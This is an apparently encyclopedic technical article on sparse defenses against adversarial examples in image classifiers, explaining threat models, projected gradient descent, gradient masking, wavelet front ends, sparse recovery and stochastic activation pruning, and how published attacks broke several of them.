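# Sparse and winner-take-all defenses against adversarial examples, and how they were broken

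## Adversarial examples, sparse activations and feature interference

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network passes a photograph's pixel values through a series of layers and outputs a score for each possible label. An attacker can change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice and make the network label a dog as a ship. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have since proposed many defenses, most of which were later broken. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, found that most proposals relied on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

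Sparse defenses keep only a few of the values computed between a model's input and its output, and set the rest to zero. An attack usually adds up many small effects, and a sparse layer is meant to leave fewer of them to add. Some of these defenses discard most of an image's wavelet coefficients before classification, others zero out most of the units inside the network, and a recent one inserts a sparse layer into a language model.

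### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, that is, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The last part usually comes down to a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the model. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y .$$

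This is the untargeted version. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

The subscript p determines how the change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

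Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. Most of these defenses were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves every value by that much, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) used this ℓ∞ budget alongside an ℓ2 budget of 0.6, which is nearly three times smaller than that length. Real attackers need not respect any such limit, but Carlini and colleagues defend the convention because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

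In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and instead either queries the model and studies its outputs or builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfers them. Most of the defenses discussed here are claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, which is a sensible standard because security engineers have long assumed that attackers will learn how a mechanism works. If a defense makes random choices while it runs, a white-box attacker knows their probabilities but not the individual outcomes.

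Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Nobody can search every perturbation within the budget, so the figure is only an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and a high one may reflect a weak attack. There is little such uncertainty for an undefended network, because attacks can reduce its accuracy to zero. Bakiskan and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that labeled 92.66% of clean images correctly, but none after a white-box attack at 8/255.

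### Projected gradient descent

The attack behind that zero is projected gradient descent (PGD), the workhorse of the field. It needs a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how fast. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats the update

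$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and moves every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss. For example, with a budget ε of 0.031 and a step α of 0.01, a pixel value of 0.400 whose gradient stays positive goes to 0.410, 0.420 and 0.430, and then the projection holds it at 0.431. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

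Attackers normally run PGD several times, each from a random point within the budget, and keep any run that succeeds. The fast gradient sign method, which preceded PGD, takes a single step of size ε.

There is some evidence that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack on conventional networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find inputs with much higher loss. But their networks, unlike many sparse defenses, had no component designed to interfere with gradients.

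### Gradient masking and its remedies

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist. PGD then fails, and the model looks robust. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a failure does not imply that there are fewer adversarial examples.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts obfuscated gradients by cause. Gradients shatter when a defense contains a step with no derivative or an incorrect one. A layer that keeps only its largest values has this problem because its output jumps whenever a dropped value overtakes a kept one. Gradients become stochastic when the defense makes random choices, such as which units to silence, so that any single gradient reflects only one random draw. Gradients can also vanish or explode in very long chains of computation.

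Several symptoms indicate gradient masking. A black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows more. A single-step attack may beat an iterative one. Accuracy may stay above zero even when the size of the perturbation is unlimited, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradient masking caused by a defense's design. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

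Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defenses that shatter gradients. The attacker runs the real model forward but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the step that shatters it. If a preprocessing step returns something close to its input, the replacement can be the identity function, which leaves the gradient unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration but usually points in a useful direction on average, so the attack can still work, though it often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement in the forward pass too worked far less well, and against one defense not at all.

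Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Write L_r for the loss when the model's random choices come out as r. The attacker makes n draws, r₁ to r_n, and follows the average of their gradients:

$$g = \frac{\nabla_x L_{r_1}(x,y) + \cdots + \nabla_x L_{r_n}(x,y)}{n}.$$

The average estimates how the model behaves over all its random draws, which is what the attacker wants to change. An attacker can easily combine BPDA and EOT when a defense is both discontinuous and random.

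A third remedy is to use query-based attacks, which don't need the model's gradients. They feed the model slightly different inputs and use the resulting scores, or only the final label, to decide how to change the input next. They tend to be slow, but they can be used even when the model isn't differentiable.

### Adaptive attacks, AutoAttack and adversarial training

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense. It may require a new loss function, a substitute for a specific layer, or queries instead of gradients. Running existing attacks at their default settings does not count. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Nearly all of these defenses had already undergone some sort of adaptive evaluation,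 but those evaluations had mostly reused attacks built for other targets. The new attacks needed no new techniques, though the paper concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of gradient-based and query-based attacks, is the standard automated test. Its settings do not depend on the defense, so results from different laboratories are comparable. It exposes many defenses that seemed robust only because they were weakly evaluated. But it does not design a substitute with useful gradients for a new kind of layer, so surviving it is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an attacker who has studied the defense.

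The main benchmark among defenses is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples generated against it as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the worst change δ within the budget, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss at that point. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 47%, and they saw no sign of obfuscated gradients. Later variants improved on these figures, for instance by adding unlabelled training images. However, adversarial training needs larger networks, protects mainly against the norm used in training, and lowers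 accuracy on clean images. In the comparison by Bakiskan and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 43.27% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.66% to 79.41%. Sparse defenses were appealing largely because they might avoid these drawbacks by training on clean images alone.

### Features, superposition and interference

The other half of the vocabulary comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. On a widely held view, each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space. With features 1 to M, directions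 v₁ to v_M and strengths a₁ to a_M, the activation vector is roughly

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i v_i .$$

A layer with d dimensions can hold only d features if their directions are all at right angles to each other. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that were given five features of differing importance to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

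The price is interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on the readout of another. To read feature j, a later layer can project h onto v_j, with v_j scaled to length one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and v_j. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also adds about 31% of that strength to each neighbour's readout. In high-dimensional spaces the overlaps can be much smaller, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

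Superposition is probably common in large models. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier that reads 1,000 class scores from a layer of 512 dimensions. Superposition does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and a threshold can filter out small amounts of interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an attacker could exceed that threshold by slightly activating many interfering features so that their effects on the same readout add up. How much real vulnerability this causes is still partly unknown.

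### Three meanings of "sparse"

Activation sparsity describes how few units or coefficients are non-zero for a given input. If a layer has 1,000 units and 50 of them are non-zero for a certain photograph, its activations are sparse on that photograph, regardless of which 50 they are. The defenses impose this property, and it is the only one relevant to evaluating them.

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data, so no layer can impose it. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, rarer features led to more superposition, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. So the claim that sparsity reduces interference may hold for activations, even though sparser features lead a network to pack its directions more tightly.

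Weight sparsity means that many of the connections between units have a weight of zero. A pruned network has this property, yet most of its units may still be active for a given input, and a network with few active units can have mostly non-zero weights. Some designs combine weight and activation sparsity. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) grouped units into blocks in which only one unit may be non-zero, and also learned which connections to drop.

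### The idea behind the defenses

A sparse layer might help by limiting how many small shifts an attacker can add together. Suppose a readout overlaps with 100 features by 0.1 each, and an attacker can move each feature by at most 0.05. Moving one feature shifts the readout by at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is negligible, but moving all 100 in the harmful direction can shift it by 0.5, which may be enough to change the label. If the layer lets only 5 features pass, and the attacker cannot change which 5, the largest possible shift is 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, a twentieth of what it was.

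The factor of twenty assumes that each feature has its own limit, as in an ℓ∞ budget. If the limit were instead on the total length of the change across features, moving 100 features by 0.05 each would use a length of 0.5, and an attacker facing the sparse layer could spend all of it on the 5 surviving features. Each would then move by about 0.22 and the readout by about 0.11, so the sparse layer would still be an improvement, but by a factor of about 4.5.

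The proviso is a much bigger problem. Say the fifth-largest feature has strength 1.00 and the sixth has 0.98. The attacker lowers the fifth to 0.95 and raises the sixth to 1.03, both within the limit of 0.05, and the sixth takes the fifth's place. If the feature that drops out overlapped the readout by +0.1 and the newcomer overlaps it by −0.1, the readout loses 0.100 and then another 0.103. This single swap moves it by about 0.2, eight times the shift that the sparse layer was supposed to allow. The individual cases test whether an attacker can force such swaps, and how many, which depends on the gap between the values that pass and the values that just miss.

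*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that the perturbation does not change which K of the N coefficients are the largest. Under that assumption, keeping only those K coefficients cuts the effect of an attack that ignores the defense to roughly K/N of its original size.

Most of the people who designed these defenses, including Marzi and colleagues, did not mention features in superposition. Marzi and colleagues argued from signal processing that natural images need few coefficients, while a perturbation spreads over many. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that human vision is almost unaffected by these attacks and copied traits of biological vision such as sparse codes and neurons that inhibit their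 neighbours. Panousis and colleagues also appealed to competition among neurons in the brain. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, kept only the k largest values in each layer to leave the attacker without a usable gradient. They wanted adversarial examples that are "evasive rather than eliminated", which is close to a definition of gradient masking. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, reasoned from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often a random one.

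Reading these defenses as ways to reduce interference is therefore a later interpretation, and it fits some of them better than others. It best fits the learned front ends, whose dictionaries hold many more patterns than the image patch has dimensions, so the patterns must overlap. Marzi and colleagues' analysis uses an orthonormal basis, whose elements do not overlap, so the overlap in the 100-feature example can only be between a coefficient and the classifier's weights, and does not involve superposition. A k-winners-take-all layer selects units, so if the network spreads each feature over many units, keeping 5 units is not the same as keeping 5 features.

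## Keeping only the largest wavelet or Fourier coefficients

A wavelet transform rewrites an image of N pixels as N coefficients, each measuring how strongly one small pattern of light and dark appears in one part of the image. Compression formats such as JPEG, which uses cosine patterns instead of wavelets, save space by dropping the small coefficients.

Marzi and colleagues use a defense they call a sparsifying front end to weaken adversarial perturbations. It computes an image's wavelet coefficients, keeps the K largest in magnitude, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into an image for the classifier. They analyze the defense for linear classifiers, for which the best attack has a simple formula.

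### The argument for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products and chooses between two labels depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. A perturbation e shifts the sum by wᵀe. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that e = ε sgn(w). No two contributions cancel, and the shift is

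$$\Delta_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\,|w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

An attacker who changes each of N pixels by ε can shift the weighted sum by about Nεμ, where μ is the average magnitude of the weights. This shift grows with the number of pixels. On a 28-by-28 image with weights averaging 0.01 in magnitude, changing each pixel by 0.125 can shift the sum by 0.98.

Now add the front end. Write ψ₁ to ψ_N for the wavelet patterns, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, and S for the support, the list of the K patterns that the front end keeps. Suppose that the clean image uses only those K patterns and that the attack does not change the list. The classifier then receives the clean image plus whatever part of e lies along the kept patterns, and the shift becomes

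$$\Delta = |e^\top w_S|, \qquad w_S = \sum_{k \in S} (\psi_k^\top w)\,\psi_k .$$

Only w_S, the part of w on the support, still matters to the attacker.

Marzi and colleagues consider two attackers. The semi-white-box attacker knows w but not the front end, and still uses e = ε sgn(w). If the weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, each kept pattern contributes about εμ to the shift. The total is about Kεμ instead of Nεμ, so the front end reduces the shift to about K/N of its undefended size. Keeping 2% of the coefficients would reduce the shift by a factor of about 50.

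The white-box attacker knows both w and the front end, and uses e = ε sgn(w_S), which produces a shift of ε‖w_S‖₁. Marzi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the front end weakens this attack by a factor of order K·polylog(N)/N, where polylog(N) is some power of log N. The proof requires localized patterns, meaning the sum of a pattern's absolute values, ‖ψ_k‖₁, grows no faster than log N.

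Their result describes the limit of large N, so it guarantees little for a small image. With 784 pixels, log N is 6.7 and its square is 44, so a factor of that size could cancel nearly all of a fiftyfold reduction. The reduction also depends on how localized the patterns are. If the weights are normally distributed and every pattern covers the whole image, as cosine patterns do, the white-box attack is weakened only to about √(K/N) of its strength, a sevenfold reduction at 2%. Trained weights are also not independent random numbers. A classifier trained on sparsified images will presumably put much of its weight on the patterns that the front end tends to keep, which the attacker can still use.

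### When the attack leaves the support alone

The whole derivation depends on the list S staying the same. Let λ be the magnitude of the smallest kept coefficient and M the largest value of ‖ψ_k‖₁ among the patterns. An ℓ∞ attacker can move any coefficient by at most εM. In the worst case a kept coefficient falls from λ to λ − εM while a discarded one rises from zero to εM, so the support is safe if

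$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon} > 2M .$$

Marzi and colleagues call this the high signal-to-noise regime. Localized patterns make it easier to reach, which is another reason to prefer them. For a 28-by-28 image with pixel values from −1 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, the flattest cosine pattern has 784 entries of 1/28 each, so M is 28 and λ would have to exceed 14. The whole image has a Euclidean length of at most 28, so no more than three of its coefficients can exceed 14. A wavelet pattern spread evenly over 16 pixels has ‖ψ_k‖₁ = 4. If no pattern in the basis were wider than that, λ would only need to exceed 2, and many coefficients could be that large at once.

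The condition assumes that the discarded coefficients of the clean image are exactly zero. Real digits are only approximately sparse, so the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one has to exceed 2εM. This is much harder to satisfy, because coefficients of neighbouring rank are often close in size. Marzi and colleagues say that their condition is "approximately satisfied" on their data when they keep 1% to 5% of the coefficients.

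For a linear classifier, the argument could guarantee that no attack within the budget changes a particular image's label. This holds if the gap is large enough and the front end's version of the clean image scores more than ε‖w_S‖₁ from the threshold. Marzi and colleagues instead measured accuracy under attack.

### Telling threes from sevens

Their test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and a linear support vector machine trained to separate threes from sevens. They retrained the classifier on sparsified images, keeping 2% of the wavelet coefficients. The attacker had a budget of 0.25 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or 0.125 on the more common scale from 0 to 1, and knew the correct label of each image.

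| Attack | No front end | Front end, 2% kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Semi-white-box (knows the weights) | 0% | 97.31% |
| White-box (knows the weights and the front end) | 0% | 94.62% |

The front end did not reduce accuracy on clean images and seemed to undo the attack almost entirely. But the white-box attacker in this test computes w_S from the clean image. This attack is optimal if the set of surviving coefficients stays fixed, and the test does not include attacks that try to change that set.

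In the same experiment, when Marzi and colleagues kept a larger share of the coefficients, the white-box attack did less damage than the semi-white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knew more. They explain that the attack changed which coefficients were kept, so the perturbation was aimed at the "wrong subspace". They add that better iterative attacks are easy to devise, but leave them out because a front end that keeps many coefficients has little practical interest.

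The group later tried one such attack, which recomputes the support from the perturbed image after each step. It was stronger than the original white-box attack at large perturbation budgets and when the front end kept many coefficients. The attack adjusts to changes in the support but still does not search for perturbations that would cause them.

### From a linear classifier to a neural network

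Most image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Each unit therefore acts as a switch. As long as no switch flips, each label's score is a linear function of the image, with effective weights w_eq and an offset b_eq that depend on which switches are on. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) uses this locally linear picture to extend the defense to neural networks. If e is the perturbation that reaches the network, and primes mark the values after the attack, the score changes by

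$$\Delta = {w'_{eq}}^{\top} e + \big[(w'_{eq}-w_{eq})^\top x - (b'_{eq}-b_{eq})\big].$$

The first term has the same form as the shift of a linear classifier, and the front end should shrink it in the same way. The bracketed expression comes from switches that flip. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove, again assuming random weights, that few switches flip when the perturbation is small enough, but they do not bound this expression for an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget.

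They also derived an attack from this analysis. For each wrong label, the attacker subtracts the correct label's effective weights from the wrong label's, projects the difference onto the kept patterns, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the result's sign. With ten digits this gives nine candidate perturbations, and the attacker uses the one that should raise a wrong label's score furthest above the correct label's. An iterative version takes small steps and recomputes the effective weights after each. The single-step version is stronger than the fast gradient sign method because it directly targets the difference between two labels' scores, whereas the usual loss mixes the scores of all ten.

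The first results for a neural network came from Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, a short workshop paper. A four-layer network with a front end that kept 3% of the coefficients classified 84.04% of MNIST digits correctly under the single-step white-box attack at ε = 0.25, compared with 8.87% for the network without the front end. The longer paper used a smaller budget of 0.2 (both on pixels from 0 to 1), a different wavelet and 3.5% of the coefficients, and added stronger attacks:

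| Attack at ε = 0.2 | No front end | Front end, 3.5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear, single step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Fast gradient sign method, iterative | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| Locally linear, iterative | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| Fast gradient sign method, iterative with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD with 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

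Without an attack, the front end lowered accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%. Its robust accuracy fell from 84% in the workshop paper to 61.04% in the longer one, even though the attacker's budget was smaller. The attacks had improved between the two papers, which is a reason to treat the lower figure as provisional.

Running the iterative fast gradient sign method for 1,000 steps instead of 100 only lowered accuracy from 75.13% to 74.97%. Random restarts mattered far more. When the attacker handled the front end in the same way, PGD with 100 restarts lowered accuracy to 64.62%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that random starting points flip more switches and so let the attack exploit the bracketed term. If so, their strongest attack relies on the part of the score that their theory leaves out.

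They tried three ways of passing gradients through the front end and reported whichever did the most damage. The first was BPDA with the identity function. The second projected the gradient onto the currently kept patterns, which is the exact derivative as long as the same patterns stay kept. The third refined that projection repeatedly within each attack step. For five of the six attacks, the identity did more damage than the exact derivative. A likely reason is that the exact derivative ignores discarded coefficients, whereas the identity leads the attack to raise some of them enough to displace kept ones. With PGD, the refined projection was the strongest and produced the 61.04%.

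Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also checked how much the sets of coefficients kept for clean and attacked images overlap. The overlap was high for most images, and its distribution was almost the same whether the defense succeeded or failed. This suggests that swapped coefficients were not the main cause of the observed errors. But none of their attacks was designed to cause swaps, so an attack that was might still succeed that way.

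### Tests by other groups

This front end remains unbroken mainly in the sense that no other group appears to have published an adaptive attack on it. It was not among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did take adaptive attacks seriously, and they describe their defense as robust to the gradient-approximation techniques of Athalye and colleagues, but all the evidence comes from their own tests on MNIST at a few settings.

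In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018), Shaham, Garritano and colleagues tested similar front ends by placing several transforms before Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, without retraining it. One transform, a coarse wavelet approximation, lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 90.1%. Their white-box attacks included BPDA and a "filtered gradient attack", which projects the gradient onto the patterns the front end keeps. Shaham and colleagues concluded that JPEG compression still performed well against both.

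The filtered gradient attack suits a front end that always keeps the same patterns, such as all the low frequencies. Marzi and colleagues' front end chooses its patterns separately for each image, which gives the attacker another target, so Shaham and colleagues' results do not apply directly to it.

*Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) reports a less favourable result for its defense, which is based on wavelet denoising. BPDA made the defense's accuracy "drop dramatically" once the attacker had enough iterations and a larger budget. A large enough budget defeats any classifier, so this is only weak evidence against wavelet front ends in general.

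### Repairing a few changed pixels

An ℓ0 attack changes a few pixels by any amount, and stickers on road signs are a real-world example. Keeping the largest coefficients does not protect against it, because one extreme pixel contributes to almost every cosine coefficient and can dominate the ones that are kept.

In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) tried to estimate the attacker's change to the image and subtract it. They model the attacked image as y = x + e, where x is the original image and e is the change. They assume that about k cosine coefficients are enough to represent x, and that e is non-zero in at most t pixels. The defender knows k and t, but not which pixels changed or by how much.

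Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with both estimates at zero and alternates between them:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \text{top}_k\big(F(y-e)\big), \qquad e \leftarrow \text{top}_t\big(y-F^{-1}\hat{x}\big).$$

F is the cosine transform, and top_k keeps the k entries largest in magnitude. The first update subtracts the current estimate of the damage from y and keeps the k largest cosine coefficients of the result. The second converts those coefficients back into an image, compares it with y and takes the t largest differences as the new estimate of the damage. After several rounds, the classifier receives the image built from the final coefficients. Bafna and colleagues trained the classifier on images compressed to k coefficients to match these inputs.

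The two parts are separable because an image made of a few cosine patterns cannot concentrate its energy in a few pixels. (The later section on provable sparse codes deals with the general form of this condition, which concerns the coherence of a dictionary.) If the number of changed pixels is at most of order n/k, where n is the number of pixels, Bafna and colleagues prove that the recovered coefficients differ from the k largest true ones by an error of order

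$$\sqrt{\frac{kt}{n}}\;\|\hat{x}_{tail}\|_2 ,$$

where x̂_tail contains the coefficients of the clean image outside the top k. The error depends on how many pixels the attacker changed, and not on how much each one changed.

On MNIST, the defense kept 40 of 784 coefficients. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an older method that picks out influential pixels, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to 31.1% by changing 55 pixels. Running the recovery algorithm before classification raised accuracy to 77.7%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger ℓ0 attack, which looks for the fewest pixels that will fool the network, succeeded on every image. Recovery brought accuracy back to 72.8%, although the defender was told how many pixels had changed in each image.

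In both experiments, the attacker targeted only the classifier, and Bafna and colleagues applied the recovery algorithm afterwards. The figures therefore show that the algorithm can repair adversarial examples made without knowledge of it, but they are not white-box robust accuracies.

### Attacking the preprocessor and classifier as one function

If p is the recovery algorithm and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(p(x)). A white-box attacker should look for a change to x that makes f(p(x)) wrong, whether or not f alone would misclassify the changed image. Bafna and colleagues had considered such an attack but thought it unclear how to carry it out, because they regarded their defense as non-differentiable.

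Tramèr and colleagues found that attacking this defense took only a small amount of programming. Every step of the recovery algorithm is a linear transform, a subtraction or a selection of the largest entries. The output jumps when one entry replaces another in the selection, but between jumps gradients pass unchanged through the kept entries and are zero for the discarded ones. The attackers rewrote the defenders' code in a library that computes derivatives automatically, placed it in front of the network and ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on the combined system, without needing BPDA.

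The ℓ0 attack uses gradient descent to find a successful change, restores the original values of the pixels that seem to matter least, and repeats the search using only the remaining pixels. Against the defended model, it had to change a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended model, so the defense added no measurable robustness.

A median of 14.8 also means that an attacker allowed to change 15 pixels succeeds on about half of the images or more. Bafna and colleagues had reported 93.5% accuracy after recovery at the same 15-pixel limit. Tramèr and colleagues could probably have lowered the median, since they skipped a slower version of the attack that tries every wrong label.

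They had doubted the claim before attacking it because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently. That made 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed implausible for any defense. If a 1 has been altered to look like an ordinary 7, a method that turns it back into a 1 is likely to misread some genuine sevens.

### Why recovering the image did not protect the label

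The recovery theorem bounds a distance. Call the bound δ and the compressed clean image x_k. The theorem places the recovered image somewhere within δ of x_k, but the label is safe only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that region:

$$f(z) = f(x_k) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x_k\|_2 \le \delta .$$

The theorem does not concern f. Ordinary networks often have adversarial examples very close to clean images, and an attacker who can differentiate through p can steer the recovered image towards one of them. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might exist within this distance. They proposed starting the algorithm from random values so that an attacker could not predict the recovered image, but did not do this in their experiments. An attacker could use EOT against this randomization.

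The theorem also has little force at the size of an MNIST digit. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, noticed that its statement omits the required limit on t, which appears only in a supporting lemma. They then worked out explicit constants for essentially the same guarantee. It applies only if

$$\rho = \sqrt{27}\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,k\,t}{n}} < 1 ,$$

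where c depends on the transform and is at least 1. With n = 784, k = 40 and the most favourable value of c, a single changed pixel already gives ρ ≈ 1.17. At 55 pixels ρ is about 8.7. A sharper proof might tolerate more changes, but with these constants the guarantee covers none of the attacks in the experiments.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended the method to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but their ℓ2 recovery guarantee may help a classifier little. If the clean image is exactly k-sparse and the attacker's change has ℓ2 norm at most η, the recovered coefficients lie within 6η of the true ones. Without the defense, the attacked image is already within η of the clean one, which is a bound six times tighter.

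## Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) sparsifies the network's activations rather than the image. Each time the network processes an image, SAP sets a random selection of activations in every layer to zero, mostly small ones, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues designed it to be added to trained networks without retraining, so it takes much less compute to adopt than adversarial training.

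Researchers reported in 2018 that they had broken stochastic activation pruning (SAP). Two years later, their attack turned out to have targeted a faulty implementation, but a new attack then broke the correct one as well.

### How the pruning works

Consider a layer with a units, whose activations are h₁ to h_a. SAP first turns their magnitudes into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{a} |h_k|}.$$

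It then draws r times from the units with these probabilities, and may draw the same unit more than once. Units that it never draws become zero. The chance that unit j comes up at least once is

$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r ,$$

and SAP divides each surviving activation by this chance:

$$M(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j/q_j & \text{if unit } j \text{ comes up at least once,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

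Dividing by q_j keeps unit j's average over many passes at h_j, its value without pruning, because the unit equals h_j/q_j with probability q_j and zero otherwise. The result goes to the next layer, where SAP repeats the process.

Here is how this works for a layer with four units and four draws:

| Unit | Activation | Chance per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
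| 1 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.760 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.478 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 2.70 |

If SAP draws units 1, 2, 1 and 3, the layer's output is (5.33, 3.95, 3.14, 0). On the next pass it may draw units 1, 2, 2 and 4, which gives (5.33, 3.95, 0, 2.70). Weak units rarely survive, but SAP greatly amplifies those that do, increasing unit 4 more than fivefold in this example.

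The number of draws controls how much SAP prunes. With many draws, nearly every active unit survives and the network behaves like the original, dense network. Accuracy on clean images falls when there are few draws. Dhillon and colleagues found that SAP worked best with about as many draws as the layer has units, a setting they call SAP-100.

SAP-100 is not very sparse. In the example, 2.36 of the four units survive on average. In a large layer, at most about 63% of units survive on average, a level reached when all activations are equally strong. Marzi and colleagues' wavelet front end, by comparison, kept 2% of its coefficients.

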